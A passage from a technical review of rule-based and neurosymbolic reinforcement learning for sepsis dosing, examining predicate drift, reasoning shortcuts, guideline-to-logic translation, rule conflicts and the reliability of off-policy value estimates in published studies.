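which is the probability that a patient ever reaches such a state under the network's treatment. This replaces the assumption of independent errors with an exact answer, at least for the modelled patients. The checker can calculate the value gap too, by comparing survival under the two policies. But the taxi networks passed exactly this kind of comparison and still differed in what they responded to, so model checking can establish that two policies behave alike without establishing why.

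### What a faithful system should report

A hospital considering one of these systems should ask for the following:

1. Fidelity for each dose and each level of severity, with a description of the patients tested and the score of a rule that always gives the most common dose.
2. The share of whole stays in which the rules and the network never disagree.
3. The value gap with its uncertainty and, if the estimate comes from reweighted records, the effective number of patients behind it.
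4. For each recommendation, whether the dose changes without the cited rules, individually and together.
5. How often the dose changes as expected when someone alters a cited measurement, along with any related ones, and whether it changes with inputs that the explanation never mentions, such as ethnicity.
6. For a written rationale, exactly what information the language model received, and whether it knew which component had chosen the dose.
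7. Which version of the network the rules came from, with all these tests repeated after every retraining.

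## Do the logical terms mean what clinicians take them to mean?

A doctor can misread a rule even when it describes the policy perfectly. Suppose a hospital's whole policy is one rule, "IF pressure is low THEN give a vasopressor". The rule's fidelity is 100 percent, and removing it changes the treatment of every patient it applies to. But a doctor will probably take "low" as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg, while the program may give the drug to anyone below 72. Fidelity tests can't detect this mismatch, because the rule and the policy use the same cut-off.

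### Where the cut-offs come from

Delphi's cut-off for low pressure (65) comes from the guideline, Gross's labels for the top and bottom quarters of values come from percentiles, and soft decision trees learn their thresholds during training.

Doctors will recognise a guideline cut-off most easily, but a formula that uses one can omit the guideline's qualifications. A 78-year-old woman with a MAP of 62 is within the sepsis guideline's lower target range for older patients, yet Delphi's formula gives "pressure is low" a degree of truth of 0.65 for her.

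The value that a percentile corresponds to depends on which patients are in the data. If a quarter of the recorded pressures are below 68 at one hospital and below 62 at another, a pressure of 65 counts as low at the first hospital but not at the second. About a quarter of the values will also count as high, however sick the patients are. Among very sick patients, a lactate that would alarm a doctor on an ordinary ward may not count as high.

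### How a predicate drifts away from its name

A learned threshold can start at the guideline value and move. Let the centre of the sigmoid be a number $c$ that training may adjust:

$$p_{\text{low MAP}} = \sigma\left(\frac{c - \text{MAP}}{5}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial c} = \frac{p\,(1-p)}{5}$$

With the centre $c = 65$, a patient with a MAP of 70 has "low" pressure to a degree of 0.27. Raising the centre by 1 mm Hg raises this truth value by about 0.04. If the model predicts a better outcome when such patients get the drug, gradient descent will raise the centre, because the training objective does not include the meaning of the English word "low". Suppose the centre stops at 72.

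| MAP (mm Hg) | Truth of "low", centre 65 | Truth of "low", centre 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 75 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The patient at 70 has gone from mostly not low to mostly low, and the printed rule hasn't changed by a letter.

The new threshold of 72 may be better. If a patient spends one hour at 58 and three at 74, her four-hour average is 70. A cut-off of 72 on the average could therefore roughly identify patients who were below 65 at some point. But the threshold could also come from a misleading pattern in the records.

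Designers can keep the centre $c$ fixed, or add a penalty such as $\lambda(c-65)^2$ to the training objective so that $c$ moves away from 65 only if the gain is large. The easiest precaution is to print the number in the rule, as in "IF average pressure over four hours is below 72", so that a doctor can dispute it. She would have no reason to question a rule that only says "IF pressure is low".

### What a rule about the present leaves out

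Even with an agreed threshold, a predicate about the current state can cover very different patients. A lactate of 3.8 is an improvement if it was 8 this morning but a deterioration if it was 1.5. Similarly, a MAP of 70 has a different clinical meaning in a patient on no vasopressors than in one on a high dose of norepinephrine. POETREE lets the patient's history shift its thresholds, but most of the rules discussed so far have no such mechanism. Predicates such as "lactate has fallen by a fifth in four hours" would help, but they would make the rules longer.

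Missing tests cause a less visible problem. Ordinary logic has only true and false, so a program needs some way to handle a lactate level that nobody measured. If it fills in 2.5, Delphi's formula returns a truth value of 0.5, the same as for a measured lactate of 2.5. If it fills in a normal value, "lactate is not high" will mean "nobody checked" for some patients. Doctors tend to order tests when they are worried, so untested patients probably differ from those with normal results. A rule should at least show when each value was measured.

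Written records have similar gaps. Singh, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives*, learned the preconditions of surgical steps from 2,660 notes on appendix operations. Surgeons often left out steps that were obvious to them, so a program that took the notes literally would treat those steps as not having happened. Singh and colleagues used a language model to fill in the missing steps, so the sequences are more complete, but some of the events in them are guesses rather than records.

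### Reasoning shortcuts

A predicate such as "pressure is low" depends on one measurement, so its threshold can drift but it still refers to pressure. When a neural network has to infer a predicate from images, notes or many measurements at once, it can learn a different concept. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut, where the system follows its rules and gives correct answers but uses the wrong concepts. In their main example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so it can confuse the two and still stop every time.

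Here is an invented clinical version. A network decides from a patient's notes and monitor readings whether she is bleeding and whether she is dehydrated. Two rules use its output:

IF bleeding THEN give fluid.

IF dehydrated THEN give fluid.

The training data indicate only whether each patient needed fluid.

| Patient | Correct network's output | Swapped network's output | Recommendation from both |
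|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding only | bleeding | dehydrated | fluid |
| Dehydrated only | dehydrated | bleeding | fluid |
| Both | both | both | fluid |
| Neither | neither | neither | no fluid |

The two networks recommend the same treatment for every patient, so training does not favor the correct one. The network with bleeding and dehydration swapped will show a doctor the label "dehydrated" for a bleeding patient. If the hospital later adds the rule "IF bleeding THEN give blood", this network will recommend blood for dehydrated patients and withhold it from bleeding ones.

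Swapping is one of 26 possible shortcuts. The network must describe a patient with neither problem correctly, or she would get fluid. It can describe each of the other three types of patient as bleeding, dehydrated or both without changing the treatment. This allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to describe them, and only one is correct. A single rule with two conditions joined by AND also has 26 shortcuts, because three of the four combinations of true and false lead to the same result.

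More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the table already contains every type of patient. Marconato and colleagues explain that building the rules into the system differently wouldn't help either, because the ambiguity is in the rules. They also point out that shortcuts leave the accuracy of the answers intact. Shortcuts therefore matter when a doctor wants to know why the system recommends an amount of fluid, not just how much to give.

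### Fixing the meaning of a predicate

The most direct remedy is to have doctors label some patients as bleeding or dehydrated and train the network on those labels. This is expensive, and a flexible network can fit the combinations of concepts in the labelled data while getting other combinations wrong. The 2025 paper *Right for the Right Reasons* proposes a cheaper version, in which a few labelled examples serve as prototypes for each concept and the network classifies new cases by their similarity to these prototypes.

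Another remedy is to add a task that separates the concepts. If the records also show who needed blood, the 26 shortcuts fall to 3, all of them mistakes about whether a bleeding patient is also dehydrated. One could also restrict the network's inputs. If it predicted bleeding only from data unaffected by dehydration, and dehydration only from data unaffected by bleeding, no shortcut would remain in this example. But both conditions affect heart rate, blood pressure and much else.

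These remedies are not yet reliable. Marconato and colleagues list four strategies that researchers have tried on a realistic driving benchmark, including labels and prototypes, and none removed every shortcut. To detect shortcuts without labels, they suggest training several networks and comparing their predicates. If two networks recommend the same treatments but classify different patients as bleeding, at least one has learned the wrong concept. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concept is right, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

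The rules can be checked before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) look for other ways of assigning meanings to the network's outputs that still satisfy every rule. A first test is to swap two concepts. Swapping "bleeding" and "dehydrated" in the two fluid rules gives the same pair of rules, so those rules can't fix the meaning of either word. Passing this test isn't enough, because three or more concepts can sometimes trade meanings in a cycle even when no two can swap. Takemura and colleagues therefore provide one algorithm that searches for all the alternatives and another that adds constraints until only the intended meaning is left. They prove that the general problem is computationally hard (coNP-complete), so the check could become impractical for a large set of rules.

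A network can also satisfy a rule by always treating its condition as false. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a system trained to obey "IF P THEN Q" may learn never to declare P true. A sepsis network penalised for breaking "IF the patient is in shock THEN give a vasopressor" could avoid the penalty by never classifying a patient as in shock. Counting how often the network declares each predicate true would reveal this quickly.

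### Learning predicates from experience

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) studied how predicates acquire their meaning in reinforcement learning. It extends BlendRL, the Atari system that mixes a logic policy with a neural one. In BlendRL, people wrote a formula for each predicate, such as "the player is left of the ladder". GRAIL replaces each formula with a small neural network that takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects and returns a soft truth value.

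Reward alone may teach such a network the wrong meaning, and could even swap left and right. A language model therefore writes a generic version of each predicate as a hint, and training penalises departures from it:

$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + c\left(1 - \gamma\,\frac{t}{T}\right) L_{\text{hint}}$$

$L_{\text{hint}}$ measures how much the learned predicate and the hint differ over a grid of positions, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\gamma$ is 1, the penalty falls to zero as the training step $t$ approaches the last step $T$.

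The table shows average scores in two games simplified by removing the enemies, with Claude as the language model.

| Source of the predicates | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' formulas | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model's hints, used unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL (reward and hints) | 3,625 | 981 |

In *Kangaroo*, the system needed both reward and hints. In *Seaquest*, predicates learned from reward alone scored almost as well as the experts' formulas, so a good score there is no evidence that the predicates had sensible meanings.

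Shindo and colleagues also found that performance in *Kangaroo* improved as the predicates moved away from the hints. Some of these changes were useful. "Left of the ladder" came to require that the player be on the same platform as the ladder, which is what matters in that game. But some predicates went wrong even when the scores were reasonable. "On the ladder" became biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earned a large reward. The reward changed the meaning of the term, as it did with the pressure threshold that moved to 72, and someone would have to inspect the predicate itself to notice.

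Shindo and colleagues could inspect GRAIL's predicates by drawing each one as a map of the screen. A hospital could similarly plot the truth value of "pressure is low" against mean arterial pressure. But GRAIL has been tried only on three Atari games, and it learns by trial and error. Its predicates describe positions on a screen, which are much easier to judge by eye than a concept like "poor blood flow to the tissues".

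### Translating guidelines into logic

Writing the predicates from guidelines means their meanings don't have to be learned, but translating guidelines into logic introduces errors. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) used language models to extract recommendations from 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also use for heart failure and kidney disease. The models turned the recommendations into rules, and the solver Z3, which determines whether logical statements can all be true together, then checked the rules for conflicts.

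An expert checked 565 translated rules and found 80.1 percent correct. In 63 of the 111 errors analysed, the translation had dropped the rule's context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" could become a rule for everyone because the sentence didn't mention diabetes. Other rules had the wrong drug or a reversed inequality. In nine cases the strength or direction of the advice had changed, for instance from "should be considered" to "recommend". A rule with any of these errors would still look clear to a doctor.

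After correcting the errors by hand, Xie and Du ran Z3 on the rules. For two rules with conditions $C_1$ and $C_2$, it checks whether a patient could satisfy both, and whether one rule allows a treatment that the other prohibits. It found 2,594 conflicting pairs:

| Conflict | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions overlap | 2,442 | recommend the drug in diabetes with moderate kidney disease; prohibit it in symptomatic low blood pressure |
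| One condition includes the other | 115 | prohibit metformin if kidney function is below 30; avoid it below 45 |
| The conditions are identical | 37 | continue the drug in patients on dialysis; stop it in the same patients |

Overlapping conditions account for 94 percent of these pairs, although the paper's abstract gives 90.6 percent. Most of the conflicts therefore affect only patients with more than one condition, whom single-disease guidelines tend to neglect.

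The total number of conflicting pairs probably exaggerates how much the guidelines disagree. Doctors usually read a prohibition as an exception to a recommendation, so the first example is hardly a dispute. A single prohibition can also conflict with dozens of recommendations, and each conflict is counted as a separate pair. In the metformin example, both rules advise against the drug and differ only in how strongly. The 37 pairs with identical conditions are better evidence of real disagreement.

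Without manual corrections, the full system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 0.861, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5 working directly from the text. The test somewhat favours the system, because Xie and Du built the test from the system's output and then had experts correct it. Conflicts that the system never found could be missing from the test. GPT-5 is also an old model, and current ones may do better.

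### When guideline rules conflict

Sepsis patients can also have conditions that call for opposite treatments. Suppose a hospital has one rule that forbids giving less than 530 mL of fluid in the first four hours of septic shock, and another that forbids more than 180 mL in severe heart failure. For a patient with both, a shield would remove all 25 standard actions and leave nothing to recommend. A system that adds up the rules' support would still produce a dose, which is worse in one respect because it can hide the conflict. If the shock rule had a support of 0.50 and the heart failure rule 0.45, the patient could get the large dose with an explanation that mentioned only shock.

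A hospital should therefore check the rules for conflicts before using them. Clinicians can settle many conflicts in advance by deciding, for example, that a prohibition overrides a recommendation, or that a rule for a specific group overrides a general one. When they can't agree on a priority, the system should show the doctor both rules and let her choose the dose. Xie and Du's system also flags conflicts for clinicians instead of resolving them.

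### When the policy departs from the guideline

A learned policy that breaks a guideline rule may have copied a misleading pattern from the records, such as doctors withdrawing treatment from dying patients. But the rule can also be wrong. A policy that withholds vasopressors from the 78-year-old with a MAP of 62 violates the rule "IF MAP is below 65 THEN give a vasopressor", even though her pressure is within the target range for her age. A policy that breaks a rule may also have found a group of patients for whom a conditional recommendation works badly.

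Forcing the policy to follow the rule would remove the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. If training penalises every departure from the rule, the policy may follow it for the older patient too, and nobody will learn that the rule needed an exception.

Forced agreement can also be false if the predicate is trainable. With the centre of "low" at 65, withholding the drug at a MAP of 62 breaks the rule to a degree of 0.65. Training could reduce this to 0.20 by moving the centre to 55, without changing any dose. The reported agreement with the guideline would rise only because the meaning of "low" had changed.

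Some rules still need enforcing, such as those that prevent an obviously dangerous dose. When the system enforces one, it can record the network's original choice, the rule that overrode it and the final dose. If one rule causes hundreds of overrides in similar patients, clinicians should review the rule as well as the network. When the network departs from a rule in a less dangerous way, it is better to show the doctor the disagreement than to train the network to follow the rule.

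### Rules that doctors reviewed

Clinicians can also check learned rules directly. An early example with sepsis records is Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes*. They used 2,023 patient histories from MIMIC-III and defined 63 predicates, such as "low systolic pressure" and "high creatinine", with cut-offs from normal medical ranges. Their rules also include the order of events, which rules about the present omit. One of them is:

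If systolic pressure becomes low before blood urea nitrogen becomes high, and central venous pressure is low while blood urea nitrogen is high, then urine output is low.

The method adds one rule at a time. A neural network proposes candidates and gets a reward according to how much each would improve the model's fit to the recorded events. The model then recalculates the weights of all the rules. The rate at which an event such as low urine output occurs is

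$$\lambda(t) = \exp\Big(b_0 + \sum_f w_f\, \phi_f(t)\Big)$$

where $b_0$ sets the base rate, $w_f$ is the weight of rule $f$ and $\phi_f$ counts how often its pattern has occurred so far. One rule connects low urine output, intravenous fluid and the heart drug dobutamine with a return to normal urine output. Its weight is 0.4535, so each occurrence of the pattern multiplies the rate by about 1.57.

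Intensive care doctors reviewed the rules and found most clinically meaningful. They amended some that were broadly right but contained conditions that made no medical sense. The amended rules fitted the records better than the originals.

Time words need the same care as "low" and "high". Several of the rules require low sodium and low chloride at the same time, but laboratories usually measure both in one blood sample, so the two results will often appear together. Monitors record blood pressure far more often than laboratories measure urea, so "low pressure before high urea" may partly reflect which one the hospital could notice first.

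Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for these rules, which explain recorded events rather than a treatment policy. Their system doesn't choose doses. The dobutamine rule means that normal urine output tended to follow that combination in patients whose doctors had chosen it. The rule doesn't establish that the drug caused the recovery, or that a policy trained on the same records would give dobutamine for that reason.

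## Do rules make the treatment policy better?

Patients may do worse under rules even if the rules match a policy and their terms mean what doctors expect. Some researchers expect readable rules to perform worse, and Pettit and colleagues' simulation seems to support them, since mortality among simulated sepsis patients rose from 10.3 to 29.0 percent as the policy became simpler. Others, including Tao and colleagues, think clinical knowledge improves a policy.

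Both sides could be right, because they tested different changes. Pettit and colleagues replaced a network with something simpler, while Tao and colleagues kept the network and added rules to it. In a simulator, researchers can count the deaths under each version. A randomised trial could answer the question for real patients, but researchers have mostly relied on estimates from hospital records.

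### How records can make good rules look bad

Off-policy evaluation relies on treatments that doctors may have chosen for reasons missing from the data. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records. Eighty are mildly ill and get no vasopressor, and 76 of them survive. The other 20 look much sicker at the bedside and all get the drug, and 12 of them survive. In the data, survival is 95 percent without the drug and 60 percent with it.

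A policy that never gives the drug would therefore have an estimated survival of 95 percent, compared with 88 percent under the doctors. If only 8 of the 20 sicker patients would survive without the drug, the policy's true survival would be 84 percent. A guideline rule that gives the drug to everyone in this group would have an estimated survival of 60 percent, even if the drug saves lives.

Statisticians call this confounding. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, notes that reinforcement learning models assume there are no unmeasured confounders, which is rarely true, and advises treating most of their output as hypotheses. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that patients also get treatments other than fluids and vasopressors, and these can affect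 survival.

Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry and learned a policy for choosing among six treatments to prevent clots. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6. Rhee estimated the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the Q-values of a fixed policy. When the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

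Rhee then adjusted the reward by subtracting the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival. A patient with an expected score of 4 who ended at 3 now earned a positive reward, while a mildly affected patient who did as expected earned nothing. The improvement fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The adjustment can remove some of a real treatment effect, but Rhee estimates that it removes at most about 27 percent, which would still have left an improvement of roughly 0.0074. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from how ill the patients were at the start.

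### Weighted importance sampling

The most common estimator for sepsis policies reweights the recorded patients. For patient $i$, the weight is

$$\rho_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ the behaviour policy. Each factor compares how likely the two policies were to choose the dose she received. Weighted importance sampling then takes a weighted average of the recorded returns $G_i$:

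$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

Here are three invented patients with three treatment decisions each. The return is 100 for survival and −100 for death.

| Patient | Ratio at each step | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2 | −100 |
| B | 1.0, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3 | −100 |
| C | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 15 | 100 |

The estimate is (−20 − 30 + 1,500) / 15.5, or 93.5, which corresponds to a survival rate of about 97 percent, even though two of the three patients died. Patient C has 97 percent of the total weight, so the estimate mostly reflects her survival. If she had also died, the estimate would have been −100.

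None of her ratios is extreme. A ratio of 3 could mean that the new policy would choose her dose 60 percent of the time and doctors chose it 20 percent. But the ratios are multiplied together, and a full 72-hour sepsis stay has 18 of them.

The effective sample size measures this problem. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would give about as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

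For the three patients, it is 1.07. In Rhee's registry, it was 0.21 percent of the patients, or fewer than 100, although each had only two treatment decisions.

Researchers commonly steady the estimate in two ways. Truncation caps the weights, which reduces the influence of patients like C but biases the result. Bootstrapping draws many random samples from the same patients, with repeats allowed, and averages the estimates.

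### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimate corrects a model's prediction with recorded outcomes. For a single decision, one patient contributes

$$\hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(G - \hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose the model predicts a value of 40 for her under the new policy and 50 for the dose she received. She survives, which scores 100, or 50 points more than predicted. With a weight of 0.5, her contribution is 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. For longer stays, the estimator makes a correction like this at every step.

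The estimate can be reliable when only the model or only the weights are correct. A correct model's errors average out, so the weights hardly matter, while correct weights let the corrections remove a wrong model's mistakes on average. But both are wrong for the 100 patients who look identical. The model treats the mild patients' survival as an effect of withholding the drug, and the weights are calculated as if doctors had an 80 percent chance of withholding it from every patient.

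Large weights also remain a problem. With a weight of 3, the same patient would contribute 190, although no return can exceed 100. Unlike a weighted average, a doubly robust estimate can fall outside the range of the recorded returns.

The choice of estimator can decide a comparison between simple rules. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used 500 stays from MIMIC-III to evaluate rules for giving intravenous fluid. The outcome was the SOFA score, presumably added up over 20 steps, where lower is better. One estimator gave 66.3 for always giving fluid and 67.2 for never giving it, with heavily overlapping intervals. Another, designed to allow for actions missing from the data, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap, and 65.9 for a rule that gives fluid only at a SOFA score of 3 or more. A researcher would recommend fluid for everyone based on the second estimator, but would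 conclude from the first that the choice of rule hardly matters.

### Delphi's value estimates

The best test of adding rules to a sepsis network is the evaluation of Delphi, which Tao and colleagues ran with and without the rules. They used several of the estimators that Luo and colleagues had recommended comparing. In the table, WD3QNE is a network whose value estimates include human expertise, and DeD avoids the treatments with the highest estimated danger.

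| Policy | Weighted | Bootstrapped | Bootstrapped and truncated | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.4700 | 0.7824 | 0.7147 | 1.2900 |
| Delphi without rules | 0.9066 | 0.7983 | 0.6223 | 0.7100 |
| AI Clinician, 750 clusters | 0.9440 | −0.3463 | −0.2218 | 0.1225 |
| AI Clinician, 100 clusters | 0.9141 | 0.8663 | 0.7790 | −0.0408 |
| WD3QNE, 750 clusters | 0.8120 | 0.7881 | 0.6962 | 0.8440 |
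| DeD, 750 clusters | 0.7841 | 0.7877 | 0.7898 | 0.6946 |

Removing the rules lowers the weighted estimate by 38 percent and the doubly robust one by 45 percent, which Tao and colleagues take as evidence that rules matter. The bootstrapped estimate rises slightly, but the other four fall, including a truncated one that drops from 1.28 to 0.86. All five use the same patients, so they are far from independent.

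The gap between Delphi's weighted estimate (1.47) and its bootstrapped one (0.78) is a bad sign. An average over bootstrap samples should normally be close to the estimate from all the patients. Each patient is missing from about 37 percent of the samples, so if a few patients with good outcomes dominated the weighted estimate, bootstrapping would lower it a lot. DeD's three weighted estimates, by contrast, all lie between 0.78 and 0.79. The tables give no intervals or effective sample sizes, so a reader can't tell how many patients Delphi's 1.47 depends on.

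Tao and colleagues' claim that the AI Clinician fails on the more careful estimates is true of the version with 750 clusters. But the version with 100 clusters beats Delphi on both bootstrapped estimates, and its 0.8663 is the best bootstrapped result of any method they compared. The same version has the worst doubly robust estimate of all, so at least one of the two estimators is badly wrong about it.

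The rules' most obvious effect is to make Delphi follow doctors more closely. Without them, its error in predicting doctors' vasopressor doses almost doubles, from 0.21 to 0.40. Following doctors more closely may well make the policy safer and should make its value easier to estimate, but it doesn't establish that patients would do better. Removing the graph neural network lowers the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value to 0.17, a bigger loss than removing the rules.

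The comparison also doesn't show whether the gain came from clinical knowledge or from patterns in the data, because Tao and colleagues removed the guideline rules and the extracted rules together. If the extracted rules produced the whole gain, that gain came from an earlier network trained on the same kind of records. A better test would be to train Delphi several times with each set of rules alone, with both and with neither, and report how much the results vary between runs.

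### A doubly robust value of 3.02

Tao and colleagues also ran DeD with patients divided into only six groups by failing organ system. Its doubly robust estimate rose to 3.0245, more than four times its previous value and more than twice Delphi's. They attribute this to DeD's caution, which keeps its choices closer to the doctors'.

Staying close to the doctors' decisions should make an estimate more precise, but there is no reason it should make the estimate higher. The coarse grouping is a more likely cause of the higher estimate. Six groups cover every septic patient, so each contains both mild and very severe cases. As with the 100 patients, a policy that avoids intensive treatment then gets credit for the survival of patients who never needed it.

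The result shows that changing how researchers group patients can alter the estimate by 2.3 points, while Delphi's rules appear to contribute only 0.58. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the six groups are themselves clinical knowledge, which may have improved the policy.

### Rules that stay close to usual practice

Matsson and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by considering only policies that the records can evaluate. With $\mu$ as their tree's estimate of doctors' usual choices in each group of patients, the policy keeps only the $k$ most common treatments:

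$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \text{top-}k(s)} \mu(a' \mid s)} \quad \text{for the } k \text{ most common actions, otherwise } 0$$

Suppose doctors in one group choose a medium dose 50 percent of the time and a low dose 30 percent. With $k = 1$, the policy always gives the medium dose. A patient who got it has a ratio of 2 at that step, and everyone else drops out of the estimate. With $k = 2$, patients on either dose stay in, each with a ratio of 1.25. If every group were like this, 1.6 percent of patients' records would match the policy at all six steps of a 24-hour period with $k = 1$, and 26 percent would with $k = 2$.

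Matsson and colleagues tested this on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, repeating the whole procedure with 50 random splits of the data. Returns run from −100 to 100. The range in the table covers the middle half of the 50 results.

| Sepsis policy | Estimated value | Range | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded treatment | 71.6 | 70.7–72.2 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8–82.9 | 64.1 |
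| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 73.7–76.6 | 628.9 |
| Best average outcome among those three | 85.3 | 68.5–95.5 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 70.9–98.9 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7–99.6 | 1.6 |

Taken literally, the last row means that choosing doses at random would save 99 percent of patients. Matsson and colleagues call their figures averages, but this one must be a median. A quarter of the results were 59.7 or lower and none could exceed 100, so the average could not be as high as 99. With an effective sample size of 1.6, each result depends on one or two patients, and since about 86 percent of patients survive, the median is close to 100. The deep Q-network's 89.3 is no more reliable. Luo and colleagues likewise found that random policies sometimes beat reinforcement learning, depending on the estimator and the reward.

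The policy based on the three most common treatments is much better supported by the data. Its estimated value is 3.5 points above the doctors', which corresponds to survival about 1.8 percentage points higher. Choosing the treatment with the best average outcome looks even better, but its effective sample size falls to 6.9.

The evidence is stronger for rheumatoid arthritis, where Matsson and colleagues studied 1,565 patients and eight types of treatment. The reward was 10 minus a disease activity score, where a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. Always choosing the most common treatment had an estimated value of 0.7, compared with −1.1 for doctors, so average disease activity would fall from 11.1 to 9.3. The effective sample size for this policy was 406 out of 779, compared with between 3 and 7 for the four reinforcement learning policies.

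These readable policies seem to do slightly better than current practice, so making a policy readable need not make it perform worse. Confounding could still explain the gain. Most arthritis patients stay on their current treatment at each visit, and doctors may switch the others because they see the treatment failing before the score reflects it. In that case, patients whose records match the usual choice would be those who were already doing well. Matsson and colleagues warn that unmeasured factors could also inflate the estimated value of choosing treatments by their past outcomes.

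### Giving guidelines to a language model

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, tested the effect of clinical guidelines more directly. They gave language models a simulator, learned from MIMIC-IV records, that predicts how a patient would respond to a dose. They then added a short list of sepsis guidelines. The table shows the results for 725 stays with and without them. The per-decision estimate is a form of weighted importance sampling that weights each reward by the treatment decisions up to that point. Extreme overdosing means a high vasopressor dose at a MAP above 95.

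| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust estimate | 7.61 → 7.31 | 4.05 → 4.49 | 8.78 → 9.46 |
| Weighted estimate | 6.69 → 5.21 | 10.01 → 7.78 | 9.98 → 10.27 |
| Per-decision estimate | 9.03 → 17.09 | 11.33 → 12.24 | 20.17 → 22.95 |
| Guideline adherence | 84.1% → 94.0% | 93.6% → 95.2% | 92.1% → 96.9% |
| Extreme overdosing | 2.87% → 1.60% | 2.60% → 1.16% | 1.72% → 0.24% |

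Adherence rose for every model, as expected, since the models had just been given the guidelines. The fall in overdosing is better evidence, because Wu and colleagues measured it with separate safety rules. The value estimates are inconsistent: the weighted estimate fell for two of the three models, while the per-decision estimate rose for all of them. So the guidelines made extreme doses rarer, but it is unclear whether they would improve survival. The models are also old, and they received the guidelines as text, which did not constrain their output the way the rules in a shield would.

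Wu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to use the simulator and the guidelines, and named the result SepsisAgent. It learned first from written examples of guideline-based reasoning, then from examples of how to use the simulator, and finally by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, with a penalty for breaking guidelines.

| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted | Per-decision | Adherence | Extreme overdosing |
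|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.8% | 0.19% |
| WD3QNE | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 | 87.6% | 1.49% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 78.0% | 2.13% |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 98.0% | 0.14% |

SepsisAgent outperforms all the earlier methods on two estimates of value, but WD3QNE has a higher weighted estimate. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report in their abstract that SepsisAgent outperforms them all in estimated value. SepsisAgent's lead is also smaller than the effect of some design choices. It leads WD3QNE by 1.29 on the doubly robust estimate, but its own score on that estimate ranged from 9.87 to 12.06 when Wu and colleagues trained it with four different simulators.

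The untrained model's scores are a reason to doubt the estimates. It scored higher than the doctors on all three, although it broke the guidelines far more often and overdosed patients 11 times as often. On the doubly robust estimate, 13 of the 14 systems scored higher than the doctors. It seems much more likely that the estimates are too high for policies that depart from the records than that almost any model treats sepsis better than intensive care doctors.

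SepsisAgent's safety results are more convincing. The two stages before reinforcement learning raised adherence from 78.0 to 96.9 percent and cut unsafe doses from 2.75 to 0.51 percent, while the weighted estimate of the policy's value fell slightly. Reinforcement learning then raised that estimate from 6.81 to 11.14. Most of the safety gain therefore came from training on examples that included the guidelines, while practice in the simulator produced most of the gain in estimated value.

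That practice has its own weakness, because the simulator was trained on hospital records and may reproduce their confounding. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which also plans sepsis treatment with a learned model of the patient, argues that neither simulation nor off-policy evaluation is enough alone and that agreement between them is stronger evidence. This is reasonable, but both methods can give the same wrong answer if the records they use are missing the same information.

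Pei and colleagues report another large gain without adding rules. Their system, in which a critic picks among doses proposed by a language model, had a doubly robust value 0.214 above the doctors' (95 percent interval 0.091 to 0.300) on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring discounting, this is about 11 percentage points of survival, slightly more than the gap between the doctors and the best possible policy on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. Based on tests with other components, Pei and colleagues attribute the gain to the critic's selection, not to the part of the system that a clinician can read.

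### Moving a policy to another hospital

Rules might help most where the records are least relevant, such as in a hospital with different patients or habits. A guideline about low blood pressure should still apply there, but a network may have learned how doctors at the original hospital happened to combine two drugs.

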